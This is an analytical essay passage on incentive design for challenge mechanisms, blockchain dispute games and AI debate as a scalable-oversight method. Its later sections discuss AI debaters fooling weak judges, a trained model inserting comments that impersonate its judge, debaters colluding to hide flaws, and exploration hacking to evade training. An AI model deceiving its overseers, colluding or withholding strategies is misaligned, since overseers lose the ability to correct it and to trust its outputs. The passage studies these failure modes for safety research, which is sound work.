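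No mechanism can guarantee this result in every Nash equilibrium. Maskin proved that a rule achievable in that way must be *monotonic*, meaning that if an outcome is right in one situation and nobody ranks it lower in a second, it must also be right in the second. The buyer likes a trade at 10 even more when the quality is high, and the seller's preferences stay the same, so a monotonic rule that sets a price of 10 for low quality would also set it for high quality.

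Moore and Repullo avoid this problem by letting the parties move in turn and using a stricter notion of equilibrium. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, each player's plan is a best reply from every point in the game onward, even at points that play never reaches. The mechanism has four steps.

1. The buyer announces the quality. If he says "high", he pays 14 and the procedure ends.
2. If he says "low", the seller can accept this, and he pays 10.
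3. If she challenges him instead, he pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the third party passes the fine on to her, so she receives 15.
4. If he refuses to buy it, she also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the quality is high and the buyer has said "low". If the seller challenges, the buyer can't get his fine back. Buying the good for 6 then gains him 8, while refusing gives him half a chance of a good worth 14, or 7, so he buys. The seller foresees this and challenges, because he earns 15 by challenging and 10 otherwise. The buyer foresees the challenge, which would leave him with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, so he tells the truth and gets 0.

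If the quality really is low, a challenged buyer gains 4 by buying and 5 by refusing, so he refuses. If the seller challenged him, she would end up with 5 − 9 = −4, assuming the good is worth the same to her as to him, so she accepts his announcement.

We can work out from these payoffs how much each party relies on the other.

| Decision | What the player has to predict | When the intended move is better |
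|---|---|---|
| Challenged buyer decides whether to buy | Nothing | Always |
| Seller hears a false "low" | That he will buy at 6 | If this is more than 71% likely |
| Seller hears a true "low" | That he will refuse to buy at 6 | If this is more than 26% likely |
| Buyer knows the quality is high | That she will challenge a lie | If this is more than 80% likely |
| Buyer knows the quality is low | Nothing | Never worse than lying |

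The buyer is most tempted to lie when the quality is high, which is also when he has to guess the most. He has to predict whether she will challenge him, and that depends on what she predicts about him. The mechanism is not strategically simple in the sense of Börgers and Li, because he has to consider her beliefs as well as her preferences.

### Slightly imperfect information

The argument also assumes that both parties know the quality for certain, and that each knows the other knows it. Aghion and colleagues show that even tiny doubts can make the argument fail.

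In their first example, the buyer and seller each see a signal of the good's quality. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely, the seller's signal is wrong about 1% of the time, and the buyer's is wrong about 0.01% of the time. If the buyer always reported his signal truthfully, a seller with a high signal who heard "low" would conclude that her own signal was wrong. In their model, she would think the quality was low with probability 99.5%, so she wouldn't challenge. But then a buyer with a high signal could say "low" and pay 10 for a good worth 14, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium. Even if the parties can randomise, no sequence of equilibria approaches truth-telling as the errors shrink to zero.

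In their second example, by contrast, the low signal is usually right when the two signals disagree. The mechanism then has an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If she did challenge, he would infer that she had seen a low signal, conclude that the quality was low, and refuse to buy. She would lose money by challenging, so she accepts a price of 10 even when her own signal is high.

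Two general theorems connect these failures to the properties the designer was trying to do without, which are dominant-strategy truth-telling and monotonicity. The first theorem shows that if truth-telling would not be a dominant strategy under a rule when the designer simply asks for the information, some arbitrarily small errors leave the Moore–Repullo mechanism for that rule with no truthful equilibrium in pure strategies. The second shows that for every finite mechanism that achieves a non-monotonic rule through subgame-perfect equilibrium, some arbitrarily small errors produce an equilibrium with a wrong outcome.

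These theorems don't imply that every small error causes trouble. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) argues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only errors that fit this pattern. This restriction seems to exclude the second example but not the first, because in the second the seller's signal can be a better guide to the buyer's value than the buyer's own signal.

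### Challenges in the laboratory

People lie in this mechanism even when they have perfect information. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested it with buyers and sellers who knew the good's value exactly and with others who were slightly uncertain. In both settings, the mechanism failed to produce the truth in a substantial number of cases. Many of the lies came from people with pessimistic beliefs. This fits the calculation above, in which a buyer who thinks a challenge is less than 80% likely does better by lying. A level-k model would explain the lie by assuming that the buyer expects the seller not to reason ahead.

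A larger fine looks like an easy remedy. If the fine were 20 instead of 9, the buyer would need to expect only a 25% chance of a challenge for honesty to pay, and the seller would need to be only 59% sure that the buyer would buy after being challenged.

But the fines cause a different problem. In the experiments reported in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), people retaliated against legitimate challenges. In the example, a buyer caught lying about a high-quality good gives up only 1 by refusing to buy it, but his refusal costs the seller 17, leaving her with −2 instead of 15. With a fine of 20, the same refusal would cost her 39. A seller who expects retaliation won't challenge, so a buyer who anticipates this will lie. Fehr and colleagues could explain the behaviour they observed by adding to the theory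 a preference for repaying kindness with kindness and harm with harm. They then used this theory to design a mechanism that achieved high rates of truth-telling.

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) propose another replacement, a two-stage procedure called the Simultaneous Report mechanism, in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*. It can achieve any rule that assigns one outcome to each situation, as long as the parties know the situation. Players must believe at the start that the others are rational, but they may believe anything after an unexpected move. The mechanism is provably robust to small amounts of uncertainty. The 2012 theorem on wrong outcomes doesn't rule this out, because it covers only mechanisms that work through equilibria in pure strategies.

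In experiments, the new mechanism produced more truth-telling and more efficient results than several earlier proposals. It worked with complete and incomplete information, and people were willing to use it when they had a choice. It still requires each party to believe the others are rational, so it reduces guessing but doesn't give them dominant strategies.

### Disputes about a calculation

Challenges work better when a referee can verify part of the claim directly. This is possible for computer calculations, and blockchains rely on it. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and calculating on it is inefficient because every computer repeats the work. In an *optimistic rollup*, a proposer does the calculation elsewhere and posts the result along with a deposit. The result stands unless someone challenges it before a deadline.

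Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe how two parties settle such a dispute, using a method by Canetti and colleagues. The parties repeatedly split the calculation in half, much as debaters split claims in recursive debate. Suppose the calculation has a trillion steps. Each party gives a short fingerprint, called a *hash*, of the computer's entire memory at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half. If they differ, it is in the first half. The parties then split that half the same way. After about 40 rounds, they are left with a single step, and they agree on the memory before it but not after it. The blockchain checks that step and decides who wins.

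Each step of the calculation follows mechanically from the one before, so an honest party can always find the error by redoing the steps. An opponent can't hide the error in claims that nobody can evaluate, as they could in an obfuscated argument. The honest party wins against any opponent if messages arrive in time and nobody can produce two different memory states with the same hash. By the lemma on guaranteed values, defending the correct result is then a dominant strategy for anyone who has entered the dispute and cares only about winning it.

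### One honest party against a million false claims

On an open blockchain, an attacker can mount a *Sybil attack* by creating a million accounts and posting a different false result from each. If the honest party has to dispute the false results one by one, the attacker can delay the verdict almost indefinitely. If all the disputes run at once, the honest party may run out of money or computing power.

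The false claims could eliminate one another in a knockout tournament. But an attacker could then post the correct result and lose on purpose by giving wrong hashes during the bisection. Nehab and Teixeira prevent this by making each claim a commitment to the whole history of the calculation and requiring proof that every later move matches it. Nobody can then misrepresent the correct claim, and anyone can step in to defend it. Each round eliminates half the claims, so a million claims take about 20 rounds, and the honest party faces only one opponent at a time.

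The tournament can be slow, because the designers assume that an attacker can block the honest party's messages for up to a week in total. The referee can't tell a blocked party from one that refuses to answer, so each round must allow for the full week of blocking.

*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) spreads that week over the whole dispute. Under its recommended settings, claims compete in groups of four, and each claim in a match gets eight hours of extra time. An attacker must therefore block messages for at least eight hours to make the honest claim miss a deadline, and can do this in at most 21 rounds. Dave counts how often each claim has failed to win its group and drops a claim only when it has failed more times than blocked messages could have caused.

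The Dave paper calculates what an honest party would need to survive an attack in which the attacker spends 3 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. In BoLD, a rival procedure, the honest side answers all false claims in parallel.

| Procedure | Honest party's deposit | Honest party's expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 ether | 7 ether | 5 weeks |
| Tournament, one stage | 1 ether | 1 ether | 22 weeks |
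| BoLD, one stage | 1,000 ether | 3,000 ether | 1 week |
| BoLD, three stages | 3,600 ether | 461,539 ether | 1 week |

The winner gets back both the deposit and the expenses. In Dave, the honest party's costs and the delay grow only with the logarithm of the number of false claims, so an attacker gains very little by spending more. A single honest party with about 10 ether would defeat a million false claims, even if the attacker is irrational, as long as the blockchain processes messages correctly and the attacker can't block them for longer than assumed.

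### The verifier's dilemma

A dispute begins only if somebody checks the result and finds the error. Suppose checking and challenging together cost 1, and a successful challenge earns a reward of 50. For simplicity, assume a checker who finds no fraud still loses the full 1.

| | Proposer cheats | Proposer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Check** | +49 | −1 |
| **Don't check** | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability of fraud, checking gains 50p − 1 on average, so it pays only when p is above 2%. Checking is therefore not a dominant strategy, even though the checker is sure to win any dispute over a false result. This is the *verifier's dilemma*. Checking wastes money if somebody always does it, because proposers then have no reason to cheat, but they can cheat safely if nobody checks.

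With one checker and one proposer, the game resembles matching pennies, and its only equilibrium is mixed. Suppose the proposer gains 100 from an undetected fraud and loses a deposit of 100 if caught. In equilibrium, the proposer cheats 2% of the time and the checker checks half the time, so 1% of all results are undetected frauds.

Doubling the deposit without changing the reward raises undetected fraud to 1.3%. The proposer still cheats 2% of the time, because at that rate the checker is indifferent between checking and not checking. But the checker now needs to check only a third of the time to make the proposer indifferent between cheating and being honest, so more fraud goes undetected. Doubling the reward instead would halve the rate of fraud.

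A large reward can also go to the person who committed the fraud. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, points out that a proposer can open a second account and use it to challenge their own false result. If that account wins the dispute, the proposer loses only the part of the deposit that doesn't go to the challenger. According to Lee, most rollups offer challengers nearly all of the deposit, so the proposer loses little.

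Lee also describes a trick that works when the proposer has no second account. The proposer offers to let one challenger win first and auctions off that privilege. Competition drives the price up to almost the full reward, and the proposer receives the money. If n bidders' valuations are spread evenly over a range of width μ, the winner keeps μ/(n + 1) on average.

Lee concludes that entering pays if this amount exceeds the cost of taking part. That condition is too weak, because bidders pay the cost before they know who will win, and each has only a one in n chance of winning. With nine bidders and a cost of 1, Lee's condition requires a range wider than 10, but the range must be wider than 90 once a bidder accounts for the risk of losing. So an honest challenger may have even less reason to enter than Lee's analysis suggests.

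### One winner or many

In *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) ask whether a better reward rule can solve these problems. They want a rule that meets two goals even if some challengers secretly work with the proposer.

- **No loss for honest challengers:** if there is fraud, every honest challenger expects at least to break even.
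- **Deterrence:** when the fraud is caught, the proposer and the colluding challengers together lose at least a fraction η of the deposit.

The designer pays a share α of the deposit to the winning challengers and destroys the rest, so the colluders can recover at most that share.

If only the first valid challenge wins, the result depends on who decides the order of the challenges.

- **The proposer sells the first place.** The colluders can outbid everyone, because they are paying their own partner. Honest challengers never win and lose the cost of checking.
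- **An outside operator sells the first place.** Competition pushes the price up to nearly the whole reward, and the winner doesn't recover the cost of checking. This assumes that challengers have similar costs, since one with much lower costs could still make a profit.
- **The order is random.** Honest challengers can break even, but the total reward has to cover the checking costs of everyone who takes part, plus the winner's cost of carrying out the dispute.

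Lee and colleagues propose that every valid challenger should win and receive an equal part of the reward, so that being first no longer matters. Suppose the proposer's deposit is 100, a share α of it is the reward, and there are ten challengers, each with a cost of 1. Each receives 10α, so α must be at least 0.1 for them to break even. If four of the ten collude with the proposer, the coalition recovers 40% of the reward and loses 100 − 40α, ignoring the cost of its own challenges. For that loss to be at least 70, α can't exceed 0.75. Any α between 0.1 and 0.75 meets both goals. At 0.5, for example, an honest challenger gains 4 and the coalition loses 80.

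Paying every challenger has a smaller advantage over paying a single winner chosen at random than the paper suggests. Suppose 0.8 of each challenger's cost is for checking and 0.2 is for carrying out the dispute. With the same deposit and the same colluding share, a random single winner allows up to 93 challengers to break even on average. Paying everyone allows only 75, because all of them have to carry out a dispute. The main benefit of having many winners is that the rule works even if the proposer controls the order. It also makes the coalition's loss predictable, whereas with a single random winner and α at 0.75, the coalition would lose only 25 whenever one of its own members came first.

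Lee and colleagues also show that the necessary deposit can depend only on the number of colluders, so more honest challengers can join without raising it. They note that this holds only while colluders make up more than 1 − η of the challengers, which is 30% here, and their model assumes that colluders are a minority. With four colluders, the result therefore applies only when there are 9 to 13 challengers. With more than 13, the deposit has to grow with the number of challengers.

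### Do honest challengers take part?

The model assumes that honest challengers always take part if they can expect to break even when there is fraud. But they pay for checking before they know whether there is any. With ten challengers and a reward share of 0.5, each earns 5 from a fraud, so checking is profitable only if the chance of fraud is above 20%. Even at the highest permitted share, the threshold is 13%. If the deterrent keeps the chance of fraud below that, honest challengers lose money by checking and have a reason to stop.

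The rule also deters less when they stop. In the next table, the reward share is still 0.5, and the four colluders are assumed to join in whenever an honest challenger finds the fraud.

| Honest challengers who check | Coalition's loss if it cheats | Fraud rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 | 20% |
| 3 | 71 | 14% |
| 1 | 60 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | – |

At least three of the six honest challengers have to check for the coalition to lose the required 70. The probability of fraud needed to make checking worthwhile falls as other challengers drop out, but even a lone honest checker needs it to be above 10%. The coalition can also open more accounts to claim a larger share of the reward. With 40 accounts against six honest challengers, it would lose only about 57, and each honest challenger would earn barely more than the cost of 1. The assumption that colluders are a minority rules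 this out, but it is hard to enforce where anyone can open an account.

Even when the coalition does lose 70, the loss deters it only if it stood to gain little from the fraud. Lee and colleagues assume that an honest challenge always exposes the fraud, so they don't compare the loss with the possible gain. If a fraud would bring in 10,000 and has a 1% chance of going unnoticed, it is worth trying, because the expected gain is 100 and the expected loss is about 69.

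A designer could make checking dominant by planting false results at a known rate. Suppose checking a result costs 1, 3% of results contain planted errors, and a single assigned checker earns 50 for each error found. The checker then gains at least 0.5 per result on average, even if the proposer never cheats, so it doesn't have to guess how likely fraud is. The designer pays an average of 1.5 per result in rewards for planted errors, and the scheme works only if the checker can't recognise those errors without checking. If ten checkers shared each reward, more than 20% of results would need planted errors to keep checking profitable.

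## When the judge errs or the debaters collude

In a judged debate, the judge's decision determines each debater's payoff. The proofs that an honest debater always wins therefore assume that the final rulings are right. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a person rules on one small sub-claim at the end of each run. This is easier than judging the whole argument, but the person can still get it wrong.

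### One wrong ruling in a hundred

Suppose the judge errs on 1% of final questions, independently each time. An honest Alice then wins 99% of single runs. But in the earlier example she had to win all 293 runs, so she would win only 0.99^293, or about 5%, of the debates she should win.

Honesty is still Alice's dominant strategy. The judge agrees with her final answer 99% of the time if it is right and 1% of the time if it is wrong, so no strategy can win more than 99% of runs. But this kind of noise destroys completeness, because the judge rejects nearly every correct claim.

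To avoid this, the judge has to let Alice lose a few runs. But a liar who hides her errors well has to defend a false final sub-claim in only 1/64 of runs. With the noise added, she loses 2.5% of runs, compared with 1% for an honest Alice. Over 293 runs, the liar loses about seven and an honest Alice about three, a difference that random variation easily obscures. If the judge allows up to five losses, an honest Alice still fails about 8% of the time, and the liar passes about a quarter of the time.

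More runs separate the two. The table shows roughly how many the judge needs to keep both kinds of wrong verdict at about 1%.

| Judge's error rate | Runs an honest Alice loses | Runs a careful liar loses | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 293 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.5% | 1,600 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.4% | 5,900 |
| 10% | 10% | 11.3% | 13,000 |

An appeal would require less judging. Whenever a ruling goes against Alice, the judge could ask four more people the same question and go with the majority of the five. If each person errs independently 1% of the time, an honest Alice loses fewer than one debate in 500, and the judge needs only about a dozen extra rulings per debate. However, an appeal doesn't help if everyone gets the same question wrong.

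Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also distinguish random from systematic error. They expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. That seems right for training, where average reward matters, but not for a rule under which a single loss decides the debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a human judge as a source of random answers, relies on the protocol to take enough samples, and treats robustness to systematic error as a separate requirement.

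### Errors that a debater can aim for

A much smaller share of wrong rulings can do more damage if Alice knows where they are. The earlier argument with three levels and 99 sub-claims per split has 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom. Suppose the main claim is false, and Alice marks 66 of 99 sub-claims as true at each split when only 49 are. She has to lie about 17 sub-claims at the first level, then about 17 below each of her lies at the next two levels, which makes 17³ = 4,913 false answers at the bottom. If the judge mistakenly agrees with those 4,913, only about 0.5% of the questions the judge might face, Alice wins every run.

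Systematic error can also stop honesty from being a dominant strategy even when the main claim is true. Suppose the judge always gets one sub-claim wrong, and Bob has learned in training to steer the debate toward it. Alice then does better by giving the false answer the judge will approve, as long as her other answers still support the conclusion.

Training could lead debaters to such places without their planning it, because it reinforces whatever the judge accepts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, points to one source of such mistakes, evaluators' tendency to favour what they already believe.

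One proposal, from a reply to a comment on UK AISI's alignment agenda, is to assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions and have the protocol report uncertainty if that many errors could reverse the answer. In the example, 4,913 well-placed errors would overturn even a correct argument with 66 true sub-claims at each split, so the protocol would have to report uncertainty whenever ε was about 0.5% or more. The agenda warns that a sufficiently capable system could choose which failures occur. Buhl and colleagues suggest another remedy, letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased.

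### A judge who learns

The definitions of dominance assume that Alice's chance of winning is fixed for each pair of strategies, but a judge who learns from past debates changes those chances. In the first table, Alice won only 20% of debates when she misled and her opponent was accurate. Suppose the judge sees many accurate debates, grows trusting and checks less, so that misleading wins 60%. Alice starts to mislead, the judge becomes suspicious, and her chance of winning by misleading falls again. Accuracy may therefore be dominant at one moment and not at another, and the behavior of the debaters and the judge can cycle even if neither debater reacts to the other.

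A designer can prevent this by committing the judge to a published rule, as Heckett and Conitzer do, or by freezing an AI judge, as Kenton and colleagues do. But a frozen judge keeps its weaknesses, and the debaters can search for them throughout training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to convince a frozen judge without a critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete.

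Keeping the judge up to date has its own difficulty. A commenter on UK AISI's post of the safety case sketch worries that debaters will ask people questions unlike any they have considered before. People may then give confused answers or need a lot of slow philosophical reflection, and a simulated judge may stop resembling them. The team replied that it hopes to find protocols that recognise such questions and report uncertainty, but conceded that debate would not be competitive if most of the important questions were like this.

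### When arguments carry no information

A judge who reasons perfectly might still learn nothing from a debate if the arguments are *cheap talk*, game theory's term for messages that prove nothing and don't themselves affect anyone's payoff. Cheap talk always allows a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the messages and the speakers have no reason to make them informative.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues apply this to debate under three conditions:

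- The debaters care only about the verdict.
- The verdict depends only on the messages and on what the judge knew beforehand.
- Each message can shift the judge's odds by only a limited factor.

Under these conditions, the debaters face the same payoffs whether an answer is true or false, so they have an equilibrium in which they send the same messages in both cases. In that equilibrium, a judge who was right 70% of the time before the debate is still right 70% of the time after it, however carefully she weighs their messages. Honesty can't be strictly dominant, because honest messages would have to change with the truth even though the payoffs don't.

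The result concerns the worst equilibrium, and Chen, Niu and colleagues accept that informative equilibria can exist alongside it. The second condition also fails in many of the protocols covered earlier. Li and colleagues' judge rules on a sub-claim using human judgement, which brings in information that neither debater controls. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters can reveal only true facts. The theorem also assumes a judge who draws every available inference, so it leaves out one of the main ways debate is supposed to help, which is by pointing a limited judge to a step it can check.

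Chen, Niu and colleagues also rank a collaborative format, in which debaters want to inform the judge, above the competitive one. Their formal result compares the best equilibrium of the collaborative format with the worst of the competitive one, so it doesn't settle which format is better.

Competitive debate did badly in their experiments. Language models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's answers and were scored out of 100, mainly on finding every mistake. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. It scored 62.1 as the judge of a competitive debate between itself and Llama 3.1 70B, and 83.5 when the same two models collaborated. The competitive debaters often fabricated evidence and made overconfident claims. They were prompted to debate rather than trained to, so the low score doesn't show how well trained debaters would do.

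### Does accurate argument win in practice?

Four studies from 2026 tested debate or an alternative to it with AI judges. In Kenton and colleagues' August study of math problems, the solver was a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family and the judge was the weaker Flash Lite. Correct answers were available for measurement but did not affect the debaters' rewards.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not collapse afterward. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, but keeping accuracy near its peak matters because, without correct answers, nobody can tell when to stop training.

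The critic's behaviour is less encouraging. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, although a version trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately, so persuading this judge of the truth was much harder than knowing it. When they weakened the judge, the critic won by bluffing, but giving the solver a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the standard judge.

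*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May, involved no training. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer argued alone. The table shows how much the critic improved a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

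| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

A simpler prompt cut the gain for the first pair to 7.3 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the assumption behind the recursive protocols, in which the judge always checks something. Rebuttals made no measurable difference here, so a single critique brought most of the benefit.

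The effect of debate also depended on the judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace the contest with collaboration. Two models with different answers look for the point that causes their disagreement, and each may adopt the other's answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, a weaker judge was right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither side could switch.

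Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage to cases where the two models come to agree, which leaves the judge no dispute to settle. Suppose the models agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time and disagree the remaining 20%. A judge who accepts any agreement and tosses a coin when the models disagree is right 70% of the time. In a debate that always ends in disagreement, the same judge would be right 50% of the time. The advantage depends on the models moving toward the truth more often than away from it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions, and they say that a dishonest model would threaten both formats about equally.

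None of these experiments tests dominance. A test would have to compare honest play with its alternatives against the same range of opponents, including foolish and hostile ones. Kenton and colleagues came closest, with matches between saved versions of each debater. In the May study, both debaters could win, and Jiang and colleagues' models had no stake in the verdict.

### Gains from outside the game

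Even when each debater has a dominant strategy, both may gain by colluding, that is, by changing strategies together. Zero-sum payoffs prevent them from both gaining from the designer's rewards, but they could still both gain from rewards that come from elsewhere.

Suppose that, besides winning, both debaters want the judge to accept certain false answers, and each values such an outcome at 0.2 of a win. Alice defends a false answer, and Bob knows the flaw. In a single debate he gets 1 by exposing it and only 0.2 by keeping quiet, so he exposes it. But if they debate many such questions and alternate roles, they can both agree to keep quiet. Each then wins half the debates and collects the extra 0.2 every time, for an average of 0.7 per debate, compared with 0.5 if they always exposed the flaw. A debater who exposes a flaw anyway gains 0.8 once, but if cooperation then ends, the loss of 0.2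 per debate cancels that gain after four more debates.

A debater who valued the false answer more than a win would keep quiet about the flaw even in a single debate, without a deal. Exposing the flaw would not be his dominant strategy once his payoffs included the value he places on the false answer. The challengers who secretly work with a proposer, discussed in the previous section, are in a similar position, though their outside interest is money.

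### Strategies that a debater never tries

Training works against such deals. If Bob even occasionally exposes a flaw and wins, training makes him more likely to do it again. A deal between trained debaters can therefore last only if they avoid trying the moves that would break it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*, where a system avoids certain highly rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them.

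Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the whole game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system rarely gives wrong answers.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
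4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The first step requires an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Proving that honesty is dominant would not replace this guarantee, because the proof would show which strategy is best but not that training finds it.

Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. They suggest estimating how much a trusted model gains by choosing the best of many attempts, training a model to predict the returns to further exploration, and looking inside the network for signs of strategies it has avoided. Another idea is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But it would also barely fall if Bob were holding back, so the test works only if the designer can trust Bob.

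A commenter on UK AISI's post objects that a worst-case guarantee would require nearly as much as solving alignment itself. If a system knows a password that people can check but that it would never produce by chance, the guarantee would have to make it reveal the password. Making a system share everything it knows that people can verify seems almost as hard as making it want to. The commenter adds that even a willing debater may be unable to explore an enormous tree of arguments, and that more training will probably always improve play, so nobody can tell when the debaters are good enough. Buhl and colleagues consider the problem more tractable than detecting hidden motives, because it concerns rewards that a designer can measure. That is a fair point about how to state the problem, but it doesn't answer the password example.

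Other commenters expect the debaters, the simulated judge or all three to work together to deceive the people in charge. UK AISI replies that a debater who stays silent about a flaw gives up reward, so evidence that no such rewards remain would also be evidence against collusion. It concedes that the sketch says little about collusion with the judge. A judge needs only human-level ability in a narrow field, and the team hopes such a model would be incapable of exploration hacking.

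Li and colleagues' protocol allows Bob to be a simple program, which would remove part of the problem because such a program can't make deals or hold anything back. Alice might still avoid honest arguments, and the designer would then miss some correct answers, but the guarantee against wrong main answers holds whatever she does. That guarantee still requires a judge who rules correctly, and an AI judge could collude with Alice.
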